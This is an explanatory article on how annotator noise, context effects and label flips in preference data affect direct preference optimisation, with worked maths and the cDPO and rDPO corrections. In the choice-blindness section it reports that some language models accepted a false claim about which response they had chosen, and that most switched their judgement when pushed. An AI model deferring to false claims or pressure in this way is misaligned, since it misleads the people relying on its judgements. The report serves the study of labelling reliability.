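# Correcting annotator noise and context bias in preference data for direct preference optimisation

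## How a preference label trains a language model

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers use these data late in a language model's training, because a model that has only learned to predict text or imitate written demonstrations can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Most people also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

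Both methods treat a label as evidence of quality. But some labels are accidental errors, some depend on the situation in which the annotator judged, and some reflect a taste that most people do not share. Researchers have therefore proposed many ways to correct labels before or during DPO training. The easiest way to see what a correction changes is to follow one label from the annotator's screen to the model's parameters.

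### What the annotator sees and records

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a simple example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey. A user asked whether the model knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. In training, this becomes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l (l for loser).

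The preference pair doesn't record why the user preferred one answer. The record would be the same whether the user knew that Zuma had left office or simply liked the longer, more careful answer. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) make the general point in *BA-DPO* that preference optimisation cannot determine why an annotator gave a label.

Converting annotators' choices into a dataset loses more information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn, and could indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers left out comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight, so a strong preference counts the same as a mild one. They also let workers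 decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

### From rewards to probabilities

To learn from such choices, a training method needs an assumption about how they come about. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

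P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore already includes some ordinary variation in labels. At a gap of 2, about 12 labels in 100 favour the lower-reward response. A label flip, where the label is the opposite of what the annotator would choose after careful thought, adds randomness that the model leaves out.

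The reward function r(x, y) also has no input for the annotator or the circumstances of judging, so the same function has to fit every annotator and setting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for cases where annotators rely on information that the reward model does not receive. People also make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of single scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, traces these choices to people judging different comparisons by different attributes.

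### Why DPO needs no reward model

RLHF would fit the reward function r to the data, then train a language model to earn high reward without moving far from its starting point. The model in training, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen starting model. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π_θ has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref.

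This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues build on it. The best policy π* multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can practically compute that sum for a language model. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

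r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x), which is the same in both, cancels. The remaining expression depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute. The language model itself therefore serves as the reward model, with β log(π_θ / π_ref) as its implicit reward. The change of variables loses no generality, because adding a constant that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

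The difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response is the margin:

m = β × ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), and training minimises its average over the dataset. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.1, the margin m is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the model's implied probability for the observed label is σ(1), or 73%. Because the margin measures change relative to the reference policy, a model can have a positive margin on a pair and still be more likely to generate the rejected response, if the reference policy favoured that response strongly enough.

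### How hard each pair pulls

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's update is scaled by the constant β and by a weight, σ(−m). The weight is 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks as the label does, with m = 2, and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks the opposite way, with m = −2.

Rafailov and colleagues annotate this term as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", where "wrong" means in conflict with the label. If the label is correct, the weight focuses training on what the model has yet to learn. They found the weight important in practice, because the language model could degenerate without it. But if the label is flipped, the same term gives a large weight to an error. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) states that the gradient on a flipped pair increases the likelihood of the response the annotator should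 have rejected.

The harm a flipped label does depends on the stage of training. At the start, the model equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5, flipped or not. Suppose ten pairs differ in the same feature, such as whether a fact is correct, and one of the ten labels is flipped. As the model learns the pattern, the margin on the nine correct pairs might reach 2 while the margin on the flipped pair reaches −2. The nine correct pairs then have a combined weight of about 1.07, while the flipped pair has a weight of 0.88 in the opposite direction and so offsets most of their effect.

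That near-balance leaves the model near a 90% probability, which is right if one person in ten really does prefer the other response but wrong if the tenth label was a mistake. *ROPO* (2024) concludes that the weighting may amplify noise, and that a DPO model has difficulty separating noisy from clean pairs before it converges. A high weight is poor evidence of a flipped label, because a correct label on a difficult pair produces the same negative margin.

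### Why two labels disagree

When two people judge the same pair of responses and choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Presumably many would have chosen differently if they had clicked the links.

The pair may instead be a near tie, where the two responses are almost equally good. If the form requires a choice, the annotator will still pick one, but the label carries little information about which is better.

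Context can also cause annotators to disagree. Task instructions, wording, order of presentation and community norms all affect judgement, and context bias occurs when they shift labels systematically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These annotators are answering different questions, so it may help to make the question clearer.

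Finally, the two people may want different things. One might prefer a short answer and the other a thorough one, and each would make the same choice again tomorrow. A correction that treats the less common choice as an error will erase a preference that someone would defend.

These causes overlap in practice, but they differ in whether a model can learn from them. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model can represent, from random variation, which it cannot. Slips and near ties mostly produce random variation. Context and personal taste mostly produce systematic variation, though mistakes that many people share, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident, are also systematic.

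Mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judge each pair. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differing preferences about answer length played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively. The samples were small and the researchers sorted them by hand, with moderate agreement among themselves, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The next section covers how often annotators contradict their own earlier labels.

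### What a single label cannot reveal

A dataset with one label per pair does not show where people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall balance of preference on a pair, however many labels are collected. If the labels split 50:50, every annotator might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or all of them might see a tie and pick at random because the form requires an answer. All three situations produce the same data, so no procedure that uses only those data can reliably tell them apart.

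Two changes to data collection help distinguish firm disagreement between annotators, random choice and hidden ties. The first is to ask the same person the same question again. If annotators fall into two equal, firm camps, two people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer every time. If they choose at random, one person's repeated answers conflict as often as two people's answers do. Formally, the gap between the rate of disagreement between people and the rate within one person's answers is exactly half the persistent disagreement, defined as the variance between people in their average choice. The second change is to let annotators abstain or declare a tie, which distinguishes hidden ties from random choice. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data built to match it, so their experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how human annotators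 behave.

Detecting the effect of context requires another kind of test. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent from one day to the next. Asking that person twice under the same instructions would make an effect of the instructions look like a settled preference. Researchers can reveal that effect only by varying the instructions or finding out how annotators understood them.

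Ordinary training does not recover the distinction between pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the same two datasets, and the models favoured one response about as decisively on both kinds of pair, even when training used every individual label instead of the majority vote. DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood.

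### Where a correction can act

A correction can change the dataset before training by dropping a suspect pair, reversing its label, or replacing the label with a soft label, which is a probability p that the first response is better. It can also leave the dataset unchanged and adjust how much each pair counts in the loss during training. The table shows the resulting pull towards the response the annotator chose, leaving out the constant β. Negative numbers mean a pull towards the other response.

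| Treatment of the label | Pull | At m = −2 | At m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | −σ(m) | −0.12 | −0.88 |
| Softened to p = 0.7 | 0.7 − σ(m) | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| Given half weight | 0.5 × σ(−m) | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Softening and reweighting have similar effects at m = −2 but opposite effects at m = 2. An unchanged label always pulls the margin upwards, however large it already is, and halving its weight only weakens the pull. A soft label of 0.7 pulls the margin upwards only until it reaches about 0.85, where σ(m) = 0.7, and pulls it back down beyond that point. This suits a near tie, where the model should not be very confident in either direction. Reversal is the riskiest treatment, because reversing a label by mistake turns a correctly labelled pair into a flipped one.

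Whether to correct for label noise before training or inside the loss depends partly on the evidence available. Before training, evidence that a label is wrong has to come from outside the model being trained, for instance from a second annotator, an annotator's record or another model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PerpCorrect, which trains a proxy language model and uses it to find and correct noisy labels in the dataset. Corrections inside the loss can use the margin, which takes little computation and improves as the model learns, but the model learns that margin from the same labels that are under suspicion. Other loss corrections need only an estimate of the noise rate ε, the probability that a label is flipped, and apply one formula to every pair.

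*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how far this circularity can go. The method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 accepts the label and 0 reverses it. Flipping every label in the dataset and replacing each weight w with 1 − w leaves the fit unchanged. A model that ranks everything backwards, with weights that reverse most labels, therefore fits the data as well as the sensible model does. The method breaks the tie by penalising each reversed comparison. This assumes that most labels are right, which protects any bias that most annotators share.

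### The datasets that recur

Four datasets supply much of the evidence on these corrections, and they differ in which of the four causes of disagreement they can expose.

HH-RLHF contains about 118,000 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The public files pair each chosen text with a rejected one and contain no annotator identifiers. The missing identifiers matter because, at one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample.

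UltraFeedback contains no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs. Because a single model judged every answer, researchers who want to compare annotators on this dataset have to simulate them. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, added sixty artificial annotators with biases of known size. Such an experiment can measure exactly how much of the added error a method removes, but the simulated errors may not resemble those of real annotators.

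Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In 8,011 conversations, participants rated up to four responses at a time on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a profile of the participant's background and stated values. Researchers derive preference pairs from the scores, and a small gap between two scores can mean that the participant found the responses almost equally good. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM seldom includes ratings of the same pair by two people.

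MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people from a pool of 227 identified annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or clear. Ties make up about 26% of the annotations, and removing them leaves 30,847 judgements. MultiPref therefore includes ties, which HH-RLHF leaves out, and annotator identities, which HH-RLHF's public files lack. However, the four judgements on each pair come from four different people, so they are still not enough to separate lasting differences between annotators from chance variation in each annotator's judgements.

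## What studies of annotators show about error and context

PRISM provides some evidence that annotators contradict themselves. It contains repeated judgements by accident, because some participants typed the same prompt more than once and the models sometimes gave the same reply.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for these repeats. They found 136 pairs of ratings in which one participant had scored replies to two very similar prompts at least 15 points apart. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, 65 also had identical responses, and in 44 the same model had also written both responses. The scores in those 44 pairs differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

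The 44 cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the search included only pairs whose scores differed by 15 points and so left out every repeat that a participant scored consistently. The 136 pairs from the looser search make up about 20% of all pairs with similar prompts, but more than half of the 136 involved different responses, which may deserve different scores.

PRISM's participants often rated several replies together, so the same reply could look better next to weak ones. A change in score does not necessarily flip a preference label, because the label depends only on which of two replies scored higher, and that can stay the same when both scores move.

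Repeated comparisons measure flips more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people re-judged 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. If every judgement flipped independently with the same probability, the noise rate ε would be 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The real rate may be lower because the form allowed ties, and changing from a preference to a tie is not a flip.

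In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. This is close to the rate at which people agree with themselves, but the two rates are not comparable because the tasks and annotators differ.

### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri and colleagues apply that finding to preference data and sort annotators' responses into four kinds.

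| Kind of response | What the annotator is doing | Test that detects it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without holding any view | Repeat the item in a later session | Leave it out of training |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the same thing in different words | Elicit the preference more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or rushing through it | Swap the order of the responses, or look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task |
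| Genuine preference | Reporting a view they hold | Answers stay the same across all these tests | Keep it, or allow more deliberation if the view is unsettled |

The tests do not fully separate the four kinds. Someone with no view will probably fail the rewording test as well as the repeat test, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating items is not enough to distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference.

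They read the 44 PRISM cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 counted as a non-attitude. A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one participant scored 87 and then 54, counted as a constructed preference because a reader could see it as balanced or evasive. One measurement artefact was a reply that only repeated the user's prompt and received both 47 and 1.

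All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as some evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it is weak evidence because their coding guide already treated generic content as a sign that no stable preference was plausible. The classification also covers only inconsistent ratings, so it does not show that 57%, or any other share, of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes.

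### The same request in different words

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The participants rated users' requests and did not compare model responses. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning, which gave 281 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

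The averages for two of the pairs are more informative than the overall percentage because they show whether individual differences cancel out. One pair asks how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security weaknesses. About 22% of participants rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, yet the group averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asks how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. A similar share, 24%, rated the versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The individual differences cancelled out in the first pair but mostly ran in one direction in the second, so recruiting more participants would not have removed the second pair's 14.9-point gap.

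The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", the other how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, and a careful reader might find the first more alarming. The comparison also has no baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. Some of the large differences might have appeared even if the wording had not changed.

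Rewording the instructions seems to have a smaller effect than these extreme cases suggest. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators rated 650 items under differently worded instructions, and no one saw the same item twice in a row. The paper reports human agreement of κ = 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and attributes a change of 0.07 to wording. It also cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

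### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering highly inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

To measure inconsistency, they grouped each annotator's prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed how much the ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The measure does not use repeated items. The cut-off for "highly inconsistent" was the median, so the label covers about half of the 100 annotators.

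To see what difference this made, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, 28 of 150, which would include verdicts that changed when the consistent annotators were removed. It would also fit 17 of about 91 prompts, if the analysis covered only part of the dataset.

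On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

Verdicts flip easily in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, and aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. A dataset of ordinary requests would have fewer prompts near the threshold.

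Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is directional, because less consistent annotators are more permissive. The correlation is strong (−0.65), but it may be partly a result of how they measure inconsistency. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm has a low ratio. One who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods has a higher ratio, but may be judging more carefully. Filtering on this ratio could therefore discard people who draw finer distinctions, along with people who dissent from the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

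### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces. When the experimenter secretly swapped in the face they had rejected, most explained why they liked it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether the same happens when people compare AI responses.

Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

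The participants' written reasons complicate this result. In 21% of the swapped trials, the written reason praised something found only in the response the participant had rejected. In 34.5%, the reason fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their choice but not objected to the swap. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check.

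The experiment undermines the idea that annotators would catch a recording error, or that a plausible written reason confirms a label. The 91% failure to notice does not measure the share of labels that are arbitrary, because participants had already recorded their choices before the swap and Wu did not ask them to choose again. An ordinary annotation platform also doesn't swap choices, and often keeps both responses on screen.

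Wu also tried the manipulation on fifteen language models, which matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback where a model supplies the labels. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some of the nine apparently did so only by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a stronger effect. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

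### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how much flipped labels harm reward models. A program reversed a random share of the HH-RLHF training labels, so the flips do not reproduce the errors of the fifty crowdworkers. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data and tested them on unaltered pairs.

Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses for the smaller model (86 million parameters). The same drop took 32.6% for the larger model (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks as the label does, changed little, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

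The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and each label flips with probability ε, then the probability in the data becomes p′, where

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips move p closer to 50% but never past it, as long as ε is below one half. For a pair with a reward gap of 2, p is 88%. If 16.3% of labels are flipped, p′ is 76%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.13. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy is unaffected, but it learns a much weaker preference.

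It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the clear-cut pairs changed 23%, not much more than the 20% from random flips at the same rate. Wu argues that structured errors do more harm than random ones. But reversing only the clear-cut pairs is just as structured and did little extra damage, which suggests that the harm depends on the kind of structure.

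Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped picked no better than chance, as judged by the model trained on unaltered labels. Its own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the outputs were improving. Wu did not test DPO. DPO fits the same likelihood, so its implicit rewards should shrink in a similar way, but it also changes the model that generates the responses.

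### Stress as a possible shared bias

Annotators may also judge differently depending on how they feel. One hypothesis, published in 2026 under the name "rater state shift", is that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material makes raters favour responses that comfort and validate over those that set limits or suggest professional help. Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting prompts would tend to shift together.

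If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, which changes their probability of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall probability moves by f × δ, however many raters there are. Nobody has measured f or δ, but with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the probability would move from 50% to 53%, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.12. Training can magnify this gap, because the ideal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap / β), which is a factor of 3.3 for β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of that ideal.

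The support for the hypothesis comes from related work, mainly reports of psychological strain among content moderators, and includes no data from preference raters. Some evidence also suggests that annotators' labelling changes as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 over the project, most clearly for two of them, and agreement fell fastest in the batches where long runs became common. This pattern looks like fatigue, but the study involved neither distress nor preferences between responses.

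The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and ambiguous safety cases. Researchers would measure features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how often it redirects them to other help. A rise in validation only on the distress-related prompts would fit the hypothesis better than a general rise in warmth. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3. Its new preference labels came from GPT-4o rather than human raters, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the cause. Testing the cause would require either an experiment that varies raters' working conditions or records of what each rater saw and when, which annotation companies keep private.

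### Which errors average out

Whether collecting more labels helps depends on whether the errors are random flips or a shift shared by all annotators. Suppose that 60% of annotators would prefer response A if they judged carefully. If 20% of labels flip at random, the share of labels favouring A falls to 56%. If a feature of the task instead makes every annotator 15 percentage points less likely to choose A, the share falls to 45%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks A in each case.

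| Labels on the pair | 20% random flips | Shared shift of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 41% |
| 101 | 89% | 16% |

Collecting more labels per pair makes the majority vote more reliable when label errors are random, but more consistently wrong when a bias shared by annotators favours the wrong response. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so any averaging happens across similar pairs during training, where random errors and shared biases have the same effects.

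However, averaging recovers only the direction of a preference. Random flips leave the share at 56% even with unlimited labels, so a model trained on those labels will learn too weak a preference. A correction for random flips has to restore the lost strength, and an estimate of ε may be enough to do that.

Correcting a shared shift requires knowing which way the labels moved and on which pairs. Repeating items is a cheap way to measure random error, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. But repeats under the same conditions can't reveal a shared shift, so some annotators also have to judge the same pairs under different instructions, in a different order or at a different point in their working day.

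## Correcting for a known rate of random flips

In the simplest noise model, every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the pair and whoever the annotator. If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, adding the correct labels in its favour, (1 − ε)p, to the flipped ones, ε(1 − p), gives the earlier formula for random flips in a more convenient form:

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

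A preference of 88% therefore appears in the labels as 73% at ε = 0.2 and as 58% at ε = 0.4. Plain DPO learns p′. Two corrections that use a known ε, cDPO (2023) and rDPO (2024), are still baselines for newer methods.

### Smoothing the labels

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is L(−m). In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed mixing the two:

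cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m).

The "c" stands for "conservative". *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that this is the ordinary classification loss with the label softened from 1 to 1 − ε. The pull on the margin m is (1 − ε) − σ(m), which reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε). Training therefore stops raising the margin at this finite value, as with any soft label. The value is 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4. This prevents a single flipped label from driving the model towards certainty, as it can in plain DPO.

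However, smoothing does not undo the flips. The flips have already moved the labels towards 50%, and smoothing shrinks the remaining distance by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, to give ε + (1 − 2ε)p′. At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 88% becomes 73% in the labels and 64% in the best-fitting cDPO model. The corresponding margins are 2, 0.99 and 0.56. cDPO therefore understates preferences more than plain DPO does, although it limits the influence of any one label.

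### Removing the bias from the loss

Sayak Ray Chowdhury and two colleagues took a different approach in *Provably Robust DPO*. They looked for a loss R that uses only the noisy labels but equals the clean DPO loss on average. If the true label gives a margin of m, the recorded label gives m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. So R has to satisfy

(1 − ε) R(m) + ε R(−m) = L(m),

and the same equation with m and −m exchanged. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is the rDPO loss:

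R(m) = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds the loss for the opposite label, while rDPO subtracts it and then rescales the result. The table shows an example pair whose true label gives a margin of 2 and a clean loss of 0.13.

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on L for the recorded label | 1.33 | 3 |
| Weight on L for the opposite label | −0.33 | −2 |
| rDPO loss if the label is correct | −0.54 | −3.87 |
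| rDPO loss if the label flipped | 2.79 | 6.13 |
| Average over flips | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation | 1.33 | 4.90 |

The average is right in both columns, but the loss from any one label varies far more at ε = 0.4. Its standard deviation is m√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches one half. To compensate for this variation, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, according to the error bound in *Provably Robust DPO*. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The bound is for a simplified model that is linear in fixed features, so these figures are only a rough guide for a full language model.

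Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, the cDPO loss simplifies to L(m) + εm and the rDPO loss to L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). The second term penalises large margins in cDPO but rewards them in rDPO, so the rDPO loss on a single pair has no minimum. The plain DPO loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but it levels off near zero, whereas the rDPO loss falls by at least 0.33 for every unit increase in the margin at ε = 0.2, and by at least 2 at ε = 0.4.

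Only contradictory labels on similar pairs hold the margin back. If a share q of those labels favours one response, the rDPO loss is lowest where

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

and this is exactly p when q equals p′. With only one label per pair, this balance depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs could escape it, and rDPO would then push it harder than plain DPO towards every flipped label.

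*Provably Robust DPO* tests the loss under favourable conditions. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, so that every pair had a clear winner. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random, which followed the assumed noise model exactly. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels.

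### Estimating the flip rate

Both losses need a value for ε, which can seldom be estimated from the labels alone. If 62% of the labels on a given kind of pair favour response A, the true preference could be 62% with no flips, 70% with ε = 0.2, 80% with ε = 0.3, or 100% with ε = 0.38.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels can distinguish random flips from smaller rewards only when the reward gap is large. For a small gap g, p is about ½ + g/4, so p′ is about ½ + (1 − 2ε)g/4. Halving every reward would then have about the same effect on the labels as a flip rate of 0.25. As the gap grows, agreement would still approach 100% if the rewards were smaller, but random flips would keep it from exceeding 1 − ε.

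A developer can therefore estimate ε by mixing in comparisons that have an obvious answer, such as a correct sum against an incorrect one. For these comparisons, p is close to 1, so the share of wrong labels directly estimates ε. With 200 such labels and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Repeating comparisons also works, but mainly for clear ones, because an annotator may choose differently the second time on a near tie without having made a mistake.

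*Provably Robust DPO* assumes ε is known but, in practice, tunes it. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH-RLHF and found that 0.1 ranked held-out pairs most accurately. Random flips in the held-out labels should not change which value does best, since they shrink every accuracy towards 50% by the same factor. But random flips weaken preferences more than they change rankings, as in Wu's experiment, so the value with the best accuracy is not necessarily the true flip rate.

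### Setting the rate too high or too low

Suppose the true preference is 70% and the true flip rate is 0.2, so 62% of labels favour the better response. The table shows the preference each loss would recover with unlimited data.

| ε used in training | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 52% | rises towards 100% |

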